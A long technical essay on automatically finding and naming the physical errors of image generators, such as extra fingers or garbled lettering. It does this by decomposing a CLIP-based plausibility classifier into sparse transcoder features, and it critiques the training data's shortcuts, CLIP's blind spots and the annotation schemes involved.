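# Finding and naming the failure modes of image generators by decomposing a plausibility classifier into sparse features

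## The problem and the pipeline in outline

An image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written request. Good ones make pictures that pass for photographs at first glance, but they also make mistakes. For example, a picture of a tennis player about to serve may have believable grass, evening light and racquet strings, but show six fingers on the hand holding the racquet. Researchers call this a failure of physical plausibility, meaning that the picture shows a body, object or scene that could not exist as drawn. One line of work, mostly from a group at the National University of Singapore, tries to find such errors automatically, sort them into kinds and name each kind. The researchers train a second network to tell plausible pictures from implausible ones, split its internal activity into components, and use a large model to describe the components in English.

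Image generators are notorious for getting hands wrong. *ArtifactLens* (2026) ranked the error types in five collections of flawed generated images, and a hand error was the most common in all five, with a share between 23.7% and 63.0%. Several of the collections concentrate on human figures, so the ranking shows little about how hands compare with, say, lettering. Generators also make many other kinds of error. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test set of visibly flawed pictures, has one category for wrong counts of small parts such as fingers, teeth or wheels, another for extra or missing limbs and heads, and another that includes impossible shadows, unsupported objects and malformed writing.

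Newer generators still make these errors. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found corrupted text across nearly all text-heavy tasks, along with distorted human figures, and *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) reports extra and missing fingers from generators without special tuning. In September, Foley's *Can you spot all the clues that prove this AI 'photo' isn't real?* (2026) challenged readers to find the clues in a single picture.

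### What the usual scores measure

FID and CLIPScore, two widely used scores for image generators, both rely on numbers computed inside a neural network. Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that to the next layer. The units that produce these numbers are called neurons, and the numbers they produce for a given picture are called activations. A classifier is a network whose last layer assigns the input to a category, such as "dog" or "bus", or here "error" or "plausible".

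*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* (2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. Both sets go through Inception, a classifier for ordinary photographs, and FID compares the statistics of the activations in one of its layers. Write $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance over the real pictures, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the same quantities over the generated ones. Then, in the notation of *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026),

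$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term measures how far apart the two means are. The second compares how the activations spread and vary together (Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix). A lower score is better, and zero means the two sets have identical means and covariances.

FID is therefore calculated for a set of pictures, not for a single picture. If 300 pictures out of 10,000 show a bad hand, the averages shift a little. They would also shift a little if 300 pictures had garbled shop signs, and nobody can tell the cause from the distance. The 2017 paper tested FID on noise, blur, black rectangles and swirled images, which are far coarser damage than a sixth finger with perfect skin texture. It is doubtful that such a finger would change FID much. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) also cites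 a large study that found no strong relationship between metrics such as FID and people's ability to tell fakes from real images.

CLIPScore does apply to single pictures. It uses CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text. An encoder turns its input into a fixed list of numbers, an embedding. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, as *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) describes: training pushed a picture and its own caption towards similar embeddings, and a picture and somebody else's caption towards different ones. In *CLIPScore* (2021), Hessel and colleagues turned this into a score. With $v$ for the embedding of the picture and $c$ for that of the text,

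$$\mathrm{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0),$$

where the cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Hessel and colleagues wanted to grade captions. For a generator, the text is the prompt, and the score measures whether the picture fits the request.

A picture of a player about to serve still matches its prompt if the player has six fingers, so there is little reason for the score to fall. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) argues that even when the score does fall, one global number cannot show which attribute is wrong or where in the picture the fault lies. In an example from *WeGenBench* (2026), a picture that swaps the colours of its two subjects keeps a high score because everything the prompt mentions is present somewhere. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) observed that oversaturated,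 high-contrast pictures can also get higher scores even as they drift from the prompt.

The problem may lie in CLIP embeddings themselves, not only in comparing them with a text. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) describes an attempt to predict human ratings of visible defects from CLIP embeddings by linear regression, and concludes that the embeddings do not account for defects. If the embeddings contained no information about defects, the pipeline described below could not work, because its classifier receives only a CLIP embedding. But linear regression is a fairly weak probe, and a classifier with an additional layer may extract more information about defects.

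*Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (Tang, Lagzian and colleagues, 2025) compared eight generators, whose CLIP scores all fell between 0.269 and 0.285 (apparently raw cosines, without the factor of 2.5). SDXL-base got the best FID, although the researchers found its images notably worse than those of FLUX or SDXL-medium. They were promoting a rival metric, so their judgment of image quality is not neutral evidence, but the narrow range of CLIP scores does not depend on that judgment.

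Other tools do better on particular errors. *Unified Backbone Refinement* uses a detector called HADM-L, which draws boxes around implausible body parts, such as six-fingered hands. Someone has to decide in advance what such a detector should look for. The pipeline is appealing because it derives the list of error types from the data.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A classifier that separates good pictures from bad ones must respond somehow to bad hands and bad lettering. *How does My Model Fail?* (Tang, Sinha and Liu, 2025) starts from the observation that individual neurons activate for several unrelated concepts. The same neuron might respond to malformed hands, snow and brick walls, so looking at which pictures activate each neuron tends to be a poor way to find specific failures.

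The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept by a direction, a particular mixture of neuron values, and the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if bad hands produce the activations (1, 0), garbled text (−0.5, 0.87) and snow (−0.5, −0.87), which are directions 120 degrees apart. The first neuron changes for all three concepts, so its value alone doesn't reliably identify any of them. The two values together identify the concept as long as only one is present. If all three are present, the values cancel to zero and the information is lost.

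A sparse dictionary is meant to undo this packing. It is a small extra module whose units, called features, usually outnumber the neurons. Researchers train it to rebuild the network's activations using only a few active features for each picture. In the toy case, three features would be enough, one per direction. Researchers assume that each real picture contains only a few of all the possible concepts, so giving each concept its own feature should rebuild the activations with the fewest active features. The training doesn't require a feature to match a concept that a person would recognise, so somebody has to check that afterwards.

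The dictionary comes in two main designs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads one layer and predicts a later one, which links its features to what the network computes in between. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a warning from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may predict a network's output accurately while using a different mechanism.

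### One picture through the four stages

Take the tennis player again, in the version of the pipeline that Tang and colleagues built for Matryoshka Transcoders.

First, a human annotator checks the picture against written guidelines on what counts as an error and marks it "error". The annotation consists only of that word, so it doesn't identify the hand as the problem. A picture of a floating cup would get the same label.

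The plausibility classifier is then trained on this picture, other annotated pictures, and ordinary photographs that count as plausible. CLIP turns each picture into an embedding of 768 numbers. A small network reduces these to 256 numbers, then to a single output that indicates whether the picture is plausible. Training changes only the small network.

The next step is a dictionary of 2,048 features. A transcoder predicts the 256 numbers from the 768, using a layer made up of these features, at most 256 of which can be active for one picture. The picture of the tennis player, which previously had only a verdict, now has a list of active features. Each feature has an index and a strength, but no meaning yet.

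To name each feature, the researchers collect the 20 pictures that activate it most strongly and give them, with their captions, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a multimodal model that takes images and text and answers in text. In one prompt they ask for something that all the pictures have in common, and in a second they ask whether the pictures share a violation of physical plausibility. For feature 104, the first answer was "Tennis Related Activities" and the second was that the figures have distorted anatomies. For feature 243, the model answered that the pictures contain text and that the text is distorted. If a new picture activates feature 104, the pipeline attaches the tennis and anatomy phrases to it without the multimodal model examining the picture.

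The pipeline needs only a generator's pictures, so it can be used on commercial generators whose internals outsiders can't inspect. However, its features describe what a classifier responds to in finished pictures, so they don't explain why the generator drew six fingers.

A dictionary trained to reconstruct CLIP embeddings directly does best by using its features for whatever is frequent in the pictures, such as buses, dogs and mountains. Errors such as extra fingers are rarer and subtler. Tang and colleagues could not search for them by hand either, because their earlier paper had more than 250,000 pictures. They use a classifier instead, based on what they call an intuition that patterns related to a task are more prevalent inside a model trained for that task. A network trained only to separate errors from plausible pictures should devote more of its activity to errors than a general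 encoder does.

That is reasonable, but a classifier learns whatever helps it separate the two sets of images. If generators often get tennis players wrong, tennis is evidence of an error, and the classifier may well learn to respond to it. A tennis feature would then be related to the task but have nothing to do with fingers.

### From LanSE to the XAI4CV workshop

The pipeline first appeared in August 2025 as part of a larger system called Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders (LanSE). Tang and colleagues trained 200 sparse autoencoders and 50 transcoders for it, each with 15,000 features, which gave 3.75 million candidates in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what the pictures that activated each feature had in common, and the researchers kept the 5,309 features whose descriptions passed an 80% accuracy threshold. Many of these concern ordinary content such as animals or street scenes, but 383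 concern physical errors, of which 163 are impossible structures, such as extra limbs, and 220 are distorted surfaces.

Matryoshka Transcoders, by Tang and colleagues, followed on 13 November. It focuses on physical errors and replaces the large collection of separately trained modules with a single dictionary in nested sizes. A revised version of the LanSE paper recommends it for adding features to LanSE.

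The work appeared in June 2026 at XAI4CV, a workshop on explainable AI for computer vision at the CVPR conference in Denver. The workshop's programme, XAI4CV (2026), lists it as a spotlight paper, and the proceedings, CVF's *The 5th Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2026), include it. Tang and colleagues also claim on their poster that the pipeline generalises to any vision encoder, but the poster includes no results to support this.

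Most of the direct evidence thus comes from one group, and the two papers share their first and last authors. Other researchers work with the same components. A tutorial at XAI4CV trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings, and the proceedings include a paper by Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas on the "semantic vocabulary" of deepfake detectors. Deepfake detection is a related but different problem, because a fake picture may contain no error. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders inside two image generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. But as of October 2026, no second group seems to have published the whole chain, from human annotations of physical errors to named features, or independently replicated the existing work.

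In the group's own showcase examples, feature 104 comes with two phrases, tennis and distorted anatomy, and pictures may activate it because of either one. Feature 648 activates on drawings and paintings, and the multimodal model's explanation is that their style marks them as implausible, but a watercolour of a normal hand contains no physical error. So for any feature in the dictionary, it is an open question whether it responds to errors or to a subject or style in which errors are common. Whether the feature's name is accurate is a separate question. The multimodal model writes the name after seeing 20 pictures, so the name may not fit other pictures that activate the feature, or it may fit pictures that leave the feature at zero just as well.

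## The plausibility classifier and what it learns

Every feature in the dictionary comes from the plausibility classifier, so it matters which images the classifier was trained on and how Tang and colleagues found those images.

### Finding the error images

Rather than check LanSE's 250,000-odd pictures by hand, Tang and colleagues let a classifier choose which ones people would look at:

1. They collected 300 images with known violations of physics and 300 without, and annotators labelled each one.
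2. They trained a small classifier on the CLIP embeddings of these images.
3. They ran the classifier over the whole collection and flagged the images that it rated as probable errors.
4. Annotators looked at the flagged images and corrected the labels.
5. They added the new annotations to the training data, retrained the classifier and went back to step 3.

They put the saving in annotation work at an order of magnitude compared with going through everything.

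This loop corrects the classifier's false alarms but not its misses, because annotators look only at the pictures it flags. If a flagged picture has no errors, an annotator clears it and the next classifier learns from the correction. Errors the classifier misses stay out of the training data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the collection contains 5,000 bad hands and 500 unsupported objects, and that the seed images are mostly hands. The first classifier might flag 60% of the bad hands and 5% of the unsupported objects, so annotators would receive 3,000 bad hands and 25 unsupported objects. The ratio of bad hands to unsupported objects would rise from 10 to 1 in the collection to 120 to 1 in the new annotations, making the next classifier even less likely to learn to flag unsupported objects such as a floating cup.

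Tang and colleagues write that the loop improves both coverage and precision. Annotators can measure precision, the share of flagged images that contain errors, as they work. To measure coverage, they would have to check a random sample of the images that the classifier did not flag, and the paper doesn't describe such a sample. Checking a thousand images would have taken fairly little work. The later Matryoshka paper acknowledges that rare or subtle violations may be underrepresented if the training data has too few examples of them.

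The 300 seed images matter a lot because the people who chose them could only pick errors they already recognised. The seeds are therefore close to a list of error types, and the pipeline's appeal was that nobody had to write one in advance. New types can still be included by chance, for instance when a picture with a bad hand also contains a floating cup.

### The training data and the network

For Matryoshka Transcoders, Tang and colleagues used 3,410 generated images, of which 2,522 contain errors and 888 are plausible. Two annotators labelled them independently, with examples of common violations to go by. The researchers then added 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, as further plausible images. (They also mention photographs from a second collection, Flickr8k, but give no count for it.)

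The LanSE paper has a test set with the same counts, 2,522 and 888, so these are very likely the same images. The annotation loop probably produced them. If so, many of the 888 plausible images are ones that an earlier classifier flagged as errors and an annotator cleared. That would make them unusually good training material, because they are easily mistaken for errors. It would also mean that the 74% share of errors reflects how the researchers selected the images, not how often generators fail.

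With $e$ for the 768 numbers of an image's CLIP embedding, the classifier computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 e + b_1), \qquad p = \sigma(w_2 \cdot h + b_2),$$

where $h$ is the hidden layer of 256 numbers and $p$ is a single number between 0 and 1 that serves as the verdict. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Matryoshka paper gives only the sizes of the layers. ReLU and $\sigma$ come from the description of the LanSE classifier, which has the same form.

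The embedding comes from CLIP ViT-Large-patch14 (ViT-L/14), which stays frozen, so training cannot make CLIP represent errors better. The only trained parameters are $W_1$, $b_1$, $w_2$ and $b_2$, which contain 197,121 numbers in total, about 23 for each training image. A network with that many parameters can partly memorise its training set. The usual safeguard is to measure accuracy on images held out of training, but the paper does not report this for the classifier.

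### A shortcut worth 89.4%

All 2,522 error images are generated, and 5,000 of the 5,888 plausible images (85%) are photographs. In this training set, the questions "is this image generated?" and "does this image contain an error?" therefore usually have the same answer.

Take a classifier that recognises generated images perfectly and has no information about physics at all. It answers "error" for every generated image and "plausible" for every photograph. It gets all 5,000 photographs and all 2,522 error images right, and its only mistakes are the 888 plausible generated images:

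$$\frac{5{,}000 + 2{,}522}{8{,}410} = 89.4\%.$$

Tang and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it requires only their counts. The table compares this strategy with two others, again using simple arithmetic.

| Strategy | Accuracy on all 8,410 images | Accuracy on the 3,410 generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "plausible" every time | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| Answer "error" for every generated image | 89.4% | 74.0% |
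| Get every photograph right and 80% of the generated images | 91.9% | 80.0% |

A classifier with a modest ability to spot errors would beat one that relied only on the shortcut by just 2.5 points overall. So even if the paper had reported 92% accuracy on a held-out mixture of photographs and generated images, that would be weak evidence that the classifier can spot errors.

The classifier probably learns both the shortcut of recognising generated images and how to detect errors, in proportions that nobody has measured. The losses below assume that the researchers used cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier, which averages $-\log$ of the probability given to the correct answer. A classifier that assigns every image a 30% chance of an error has a loss of 0.61. One that assigns photographs a chance of zero and generated images a chance of 74% has a loss of 0.23, so recognising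 generated images removes about 62% of the loss. The classifier can reduce the remaining 38% only by telling bad generated images from good ones (or by memorising them), so the shortcut doesn't stop it from learning about errors.

This affects the features because the transcoder has to predict all 256 hidden numbers, including any that mainly separate photographs from everything else. Feature 648, on painting style, is roughly what one would expect from such a classifier, since paintings are not photographs.

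The nearest thing to a test on generated images alone is in the LanSE paper, where the error features were 76.6% accurate on 3,410 annotated images. That is 2.6 points better than answering "error" for every image, which would score 74.0%. The features come from transcoders on an earlier classifier, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but the small margin is not very encouraging.

Several tests could settle the matter:

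- **Score the classifier on held-out generated images only.** The fairest measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of error images that the classifier catches and the share of plausible images that it clears. The pure shortcut catches 100% and clears none, so it scores 50%.
- **Retrain without the photographs.** The training set shrinks to 3,410 images, but being generated no longer predicts anything. Features that disappear from the dictionary probably depended on the shortcut. The original classifier took about an hour to train on a single GPU, so this would be cheap.
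- **Use pairs that differ only in the error.** *SalArt-VQA* contains 119 generated images in which the researchers edited one region of the body to introduce a defect, along with the originals. The originals may have other flaws, so the quantity to look at is the change in the classifier's output within each pair. A detector of generated images would give both members roughly the same score.

### What detectors of generated images respond to

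A lot of research on detectors of AI-generated images supports the worry about shortcuts. It suggests that detectors find easy cues, which often have nothing to do with what the picture shows.

File format is the best-documented case. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) describes datasets in which every real image is a compressed JPEG file and every generated image is lossless. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) used a popular dataset, GenImage, to show that detectors learn from compression and image size. When they removed these biases, the detectors coped much better with JPEG compression, and their performance on images from other generators changed significantly. In one collection that *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined, the JPEG header alone was enough to separate real images from generated ones. *BIAS-ID* (2026) found that some detectors'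 scores fall as JPEG compression increases, to the point where the verdict depends mostly on compression.

A detector can also learn from what generated images lack. *Stay-Positive* (2025) discusses training data with real images from COCO and LSUN. If some of the real images carry traces of WEBP compression, a detector may treat the absence of those traces as a sign of a fake. Similarly, a plausibility classifier could learn to treat the absence of a photograph's usual traces as a sign of a physical error.

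It is unclear how much of this applies to a classifier on CLIP embeddings. The standard ViT-L/14 encoder shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which should remove some of the compression traces. But *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) found that detectors largely respond to a trace that the generator's autoencoder leaves across the whole image. The paper also cites earlier work that detected generated images with lightweight classifiers on CLIP embeddings.

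Subject matter can be a cue too. *CO-SPY* (2025) tested two detectors trained to separate MSCOCO photographs from images that Stable Diffusion had made from MSCOCO captions. The detectors did well on images that newer generators made from MSCOCO captions, but their accuracy dropped on images made from another collection's captions. The plausibility classifier also has MSCOCO photographs as one class. For LanSE, the generators used captions from several collections, including TextCaps, which concentrates on pictures containing text. If the 3,410 images have the same origin, a shop sign might count slightly towards "error" however well the generator drew the letters.

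The most relevant study, *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such detectors use visible errors. People outlined the errors in about 3,000 generated images, and the study compared these outlines with the regions that seven existing detectors relied on. For the two most accurate detectors, at 82.5% and 76.5%, those regions overlapped the human outlines by only 9.0% and 2.9% (the shared area divided by the combined area). The detectors also weren't consistently better on images with visible errors than on images without any. The plausibility classifier may do better, because it can learn from 888 generated images that count as plausible, whereas these detectors had no annotations of physical errors to learn from. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a network will use a malformed hand when an easier cue is available.

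Researchers now try to design datasets that lack the cue. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) pairs real images with generated versions of the same content, and also tests on data where both classes have similar compression. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a related method that passes real images through a generator's autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds them, so that real and fake images match in content and size.

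A variant of this would suit the plausibility classifier well. One could pass the 5,000 photographs through an autoencoder and keep the annotation "plausible", so that the photographs carry traces of generation but their hands still have five fingers. One would need to check that the autoencoder doesn't garble small faces or lettering. This wouldn't remove every cue, and *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) warns that detectors can still overfit to unknown shortcuts after researchers have suppressed the known ones.

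### What CLIP embeddings leave out

Suppose somebody fixed the training data. The classifier would still receive only 768 numbers per image, and they might not record the error.

The limit is easy to state. Leaving aside the top-k rule, feature $i$ of the transcoder has the activation $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot e + b_i)$. For two images with embeddings $e$ and $e'$,

$$|z_i(e) - z_i(e')| \le \|w_i\| \, \|e - e'\|.$$

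A feature can only represent an error that changes the image's embedding. Suppose two pictures of a tennis player are the same except that one hand has five fingers in the first and six in the second. If their embeddings are nearly the same, every feature has nearly the same activation on both pictures, unless its weights are very large. If the embeddings are identical, no classifier or dictionary that uses them can tell the pictures apart.

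Hands are likely to cause trouble because they can take up so few pixels. ViT-L/14 cuts the shrunken image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A hand that takes up a twentieth of the picture's width is about 11 pixels across, less than one patch, and an extra finger is perhaps two pixels wide.

CLIP's training doesn't help much either. People who write captions mention the tennis player and the racquet, but not that the player has five fingers. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) links weak counting and left/right judgments to this habit. Captions rarely state such details, and when they do, the rest of the caption is usually enough to match it to the right picture, so the model can ignore the detail during training. The same study found that models count small numbers better than large ones, so counting fingers may be somewhat easier than counting larger groups. *Helping CLIP See Both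 the Forest and the Trees* (2025) similarly found that CLIP relies more on the overall label of an image than on local details such as a fluffy tail.

Tests of CLIP support some of this. *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (2025) summarises work showing that CLIP counts unreliably and reasons poorly about space. The MMVP-VLM benchmark, which *un²CLIP* (2025) uses, contains pairs of images that are close together in CLIP's embeddings but far apart in those of DINOv2, another image encoder. The pairs fall into nine groups, including counts, positions, text, and structural and physical characteristics. Worryingly, these groups resemble the errors the pipeline is meant to find. But the benchmark's makers searched for pairs that CLIP confuses, so the benchmark shows that these blind spots exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

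Much of this evidence may not apply to the plausibility classifier, because many of the tests measure whether CLIP matches an image to the right caption, and the classifier doesn't use captions. The image embedding might contain the information even if matching it with text fails to retrieve it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) supports this. The researchers made crowded scenes of, for example, green spheres and red cubes, and trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings to detect a single object with the wrong combination of color and shape, such as a red sphere. Accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects in the scene.

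Object position is harder to read from an image's embedding when the photograph is cluttered. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten encoders, including a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. Such encoders compute features for each patch and then pool them into one embedding per image. On clean photographs of two objects, a linear classifier could tell from the pooled embedding which object was on the left, with accuracies between 65% and 94%. On cluttered photographs, accuracy was 48% to 53%, which is chance.

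They also pasted two objects onto a plain background and swapped their positions. The pooled embedding recorded almost perfectly whether the objects were side by side or one above the other. For nine of the ten encoders, it did not record which object was where, and even classifiers with extra layers couldn't recover this. The patch features still contained this information, so pooling had lost it.

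None of these experiments is about fingers, and it is an open question whether ViT-L/14's embedding still contains information about a sixth finger after pooling. A good test would be to embed both pictures from each pair in *SalArt-VQA* and see whether any classifier can learn to tell the damaged one from the original. LanSE lists among its limitations that its features inherit CLIP's weaknesses and may underrepresent patterns with complex spatial relationships.

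When the embedding loses an error, the image keeps its "error" annotation, and training still penalises the classifier for getting the image wrong. The classifier can then reduce the penalty only by using things the embedding does contain that tend to accompany such errors, like a tennis match, a crowd or a person holding something. An error that CLIP fails to encode may therefore show up in the dictionary as a subject feature, and people who look at that feature's top images will find plenty of bad hands.

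### Marking where the error is

Each annotation covers the whole image, so the court and the racquet in the tennis picture get the same "error" label as the hand. The classifier has to learn from thousands of examples which of them caused the label. Other groups have collected annotations that locate errors more precisely.

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset in which annotators marked points on the implausible parts of generated images. Each point stands for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, which covers about 0.8% of a square image. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) uses discs of the same size in GenBlemish-27K and adds a category and a short description to each. That dataset has 27,507 marked regions in 6,025 images, or 4.6 per image. *MagicMirror* (2025) is much larger, with 343,269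 images, and its annotators could give an image several labels at different levels of detail. These labels identify the kind of error but apply to the whole image.

Xiao and colleagues compare their dataset, X-AIGD, with several others. Three annotators in turn checked each X-AIGD image for errors that the others had missed, and every generated image has a real counterpart with similar content.

| Dataset | What annotators mark | Types of error |
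|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka training data | whole image | none, only "error" or "plausible" |
| MagicMirror | whole image | several levels of labels |
| RichHF-18K | points | none |
| GenBlemish-27K | points with a fixed radius | a category and a description |
| SynArtifact | boxes | 13 |
| PAL4VST | exact outlines | none |
| SynthScars | exact outlines | 3 |
| X-AIGD | exact outlines | 7 |

The datasets define errors differently. According to *ArtifactLens*, the classes in SynArtifact include illegible letters and duplicated components, but also localised blur and odd facial expressions, which are physically possible. In GenBlemish-27K, hands account for 46.8% of the marked regions and faces for another 15.7%, so a classifier trained on it would get few examples of errors such as floating cups.

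Training on regions would nevertheless help with both of the classifier's main problems. The sound parts of a flawed image would become examples of "plausible", and they share the flawed parts' generator, file format and scene. Knowing that a region was generated would then not help predict whether it contains an error. A classifier that judges regions would also naturally use CLIP's patch features instead of the pooled embedding, which would give it details that pooling loses. Each feature in the resulting dictionary would come with a location, making it much easier to check whether a "distorted anatomy" feature responds to a tennis player's hand or to the net.

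Xiao and colleagues trained an image network to outline errors, using their own annotations. It found 54.2% of the annotated pixels for distorted symbols, such as malformed letters, and 43.8% of the pixels it marked as distorted symbols were correct. It found 50.1% of the annotated pixels for faulty edges and shapes, and 0.3% for violations of physics, such as wrong reflections.

Region marks didn't get rid of subject shortcuts either. The network tended to associate certain objects, such as horses, with structural errors, and struggled to tell well-drawn ones from malformed ones. If most horses in the training data have malformed legs, marking any horse's legs as the error will usually be right. Fixing this would take many more outlined images in which the horse is fine.

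Some errors also have no obvious region. When a cup floats above a table, both objects are drawn correctly, and the error is the gap between them. An annotator can outline the cup, but a classifier that uses only the pixels inside the outline will classify it as plausible.

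## From classifier activations to sparse features

The next stage of the pipeline is the dictionary. Its two main designs, the SAE and the transcoder, have the same structure but different training targets.

### Two dictionaries with different targets

Tang and colleagues number the classifier's layers from the end, so $h_2$ is the CLIP embedding (called $e$ above) and $h_1$ is the hidden layer of 256 numbers (called $h$ above). Both kinds of dictionary read the embedding and compute

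$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h_2 + b_{\mathrm{enc}})), \qquad \text{prediction} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ contains one activation per feature. Each feature has a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ that determines which embeddings activate it. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations for the picture and sets the rest to zero. Each feature then adds its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, multiplied by its activation, to the prediction.

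Training adjusts all these weights to make the average squared error as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h_2 - \text{prediction}\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h_1 - \text{prediction}\|^2.$$

The SAE rebuilds its own input, while the transcoder predicts the hidden layer.

An SAE benefits from a feature for anything that varies a lot between embeddings, such as evening light. The same feature helps a transcoder only if the hidden layer depends on evening light.

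Since $W_1$ maps the embedding's 768 numbers to 256, the embedding can change along at least 512 independent directions without affecting the hidden layer. Features that follow those directions may help an SAE, but they don't help a transcoder.

However, the hidden layer may still contain a lot of information unrelated to errors. The weights in $W_1$ normally start out random, and 256 random mixtures of the embedding roughly preserve which pictures resemble each other. Training changes the weights only as far as this helps the verdict, so buses, dogs and mountains are probably still distinguishable afterwards. The transcoder's loss also counts all 256 hidden numbers equally, even those that barely affect the verdict. One could fix this by multiplying each hidden number by its weight in $w_2$ before training the transcoder.

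### A small example by hand

Suppose that an embedding has only three numbers, which measure tennis, a malformed hand and evening light. (Real embedding numbers don't have such clear meanings.) The picture of the tennis player has $h_2 = (2, 1, 3)$. The classifier has two hidden numbers. The first equals the hand number, and the second is the sum of the tennis and hand numbers. Neither depends on the light. The transcoder's target is therefore $h_1 = (1, 3)$.

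The transcoder has four features, and at most two can be active.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Bias | Weighted sum plus bias | After ReLU | After top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU removes feature 4 and the top-2 rule removes feature 3. Let the decoder columns of the remaining features be (0, 1) for feature 1 and (0.8, 0.6) for feature 2, with no decoder bias. Then the prediction is

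$$2 \cdot (0, 1) + 1.5 \cdot (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2,\ 2.9),$$

and the squared error is $(1 - 1.2)^2 + (3 - 2.9)^2 = 0.05$. Without the hand feature, the prediction would be (0, 2) and the error would rise to 2.

An SAE for the same example has one feature for each of the three embedding numbers, again with at most two active. If it keeps tennis and the hand, it rebuilds (2, 1, 0), and the error is 9 because the light is missing. If it keeps tennis and the light, it rebuilds (2, 0, 3), and the error is 1. The SAE's target therefore favours dropping the hand, whereas the transcoder's target favours keeping it.

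The tennis feature remains in both cases. The toy classifier uses tennis as evidence of an error, so the transcoder needs a feature for it. Changing the target removes features that the classifier does not use, but not those for shortcuts it has learned.

### LanSE's 250 dictionaries

In LanSE, Tang and colleagues used both kinds of dictionary. They meant the SAEs to cover general content and the transcoders to find rare patterns, such as physical errors, that SAEs might miss. The transcoders supplied 750,000 of the 3.75 million candidate features. Each dictionary allowed at most 32 active features per input. The researchers trained the dictionaries on different subsets of the data, partly because separately trained dictionaries tend to learn different features. They then kept about one in 700 of the candidate features.

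That is a very low yield, although many of the rejected features were probably near-duplicates of each other. The main text doesn't report how many of the 5,309 features that passed the filter came from each type of dictionary. If transcoders supplied much more than a fifth of them, that would be useful evidence about transcoders on images.

The input to the LanSE dictionaries was the image embedding joined to the caption embedding, so a tennis feature could activate because the caption contained the word "tennis". Tang and colleagues later trained image-only versions to match the activations of the originals. These versions work without captions, but they may still have features that the captions helped to shape.

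Another oddity is that LanSE's formulas also apply a ReLU to the decoder's output. This is harmless for a transcoder, because the hidden activations it predicts are never negative. But CLIP embeddings contain negative values, which an SAE with this decoder could not reproduce. If the code matches the formulas, LanSE's SAEs were at a disadvantage unrelated to their choice of target.

Matryoshka Transcoders are much less sparse than the LanSE dictionaries. At full size, up to 12.5% of their features (256 of 2,048) can be active for one picture, compared with 0.2% in each LanSE dictionary.

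### Transcoders against SAEs in language models

Most of the evidence on transcoders comes from language models. The layers of these models contain small networks called MLPs, and a transcoder usually learns to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input.

Other researchers had already proposed transcoders, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) gave the first thorough account of them in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They wanted to trace how a feature in one layer influences features in later layers. With SAEs before and after an MLP, the strength of the connection changes with the text, whereas with transcoders the influence is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight that can be calculated from the two transcoders.

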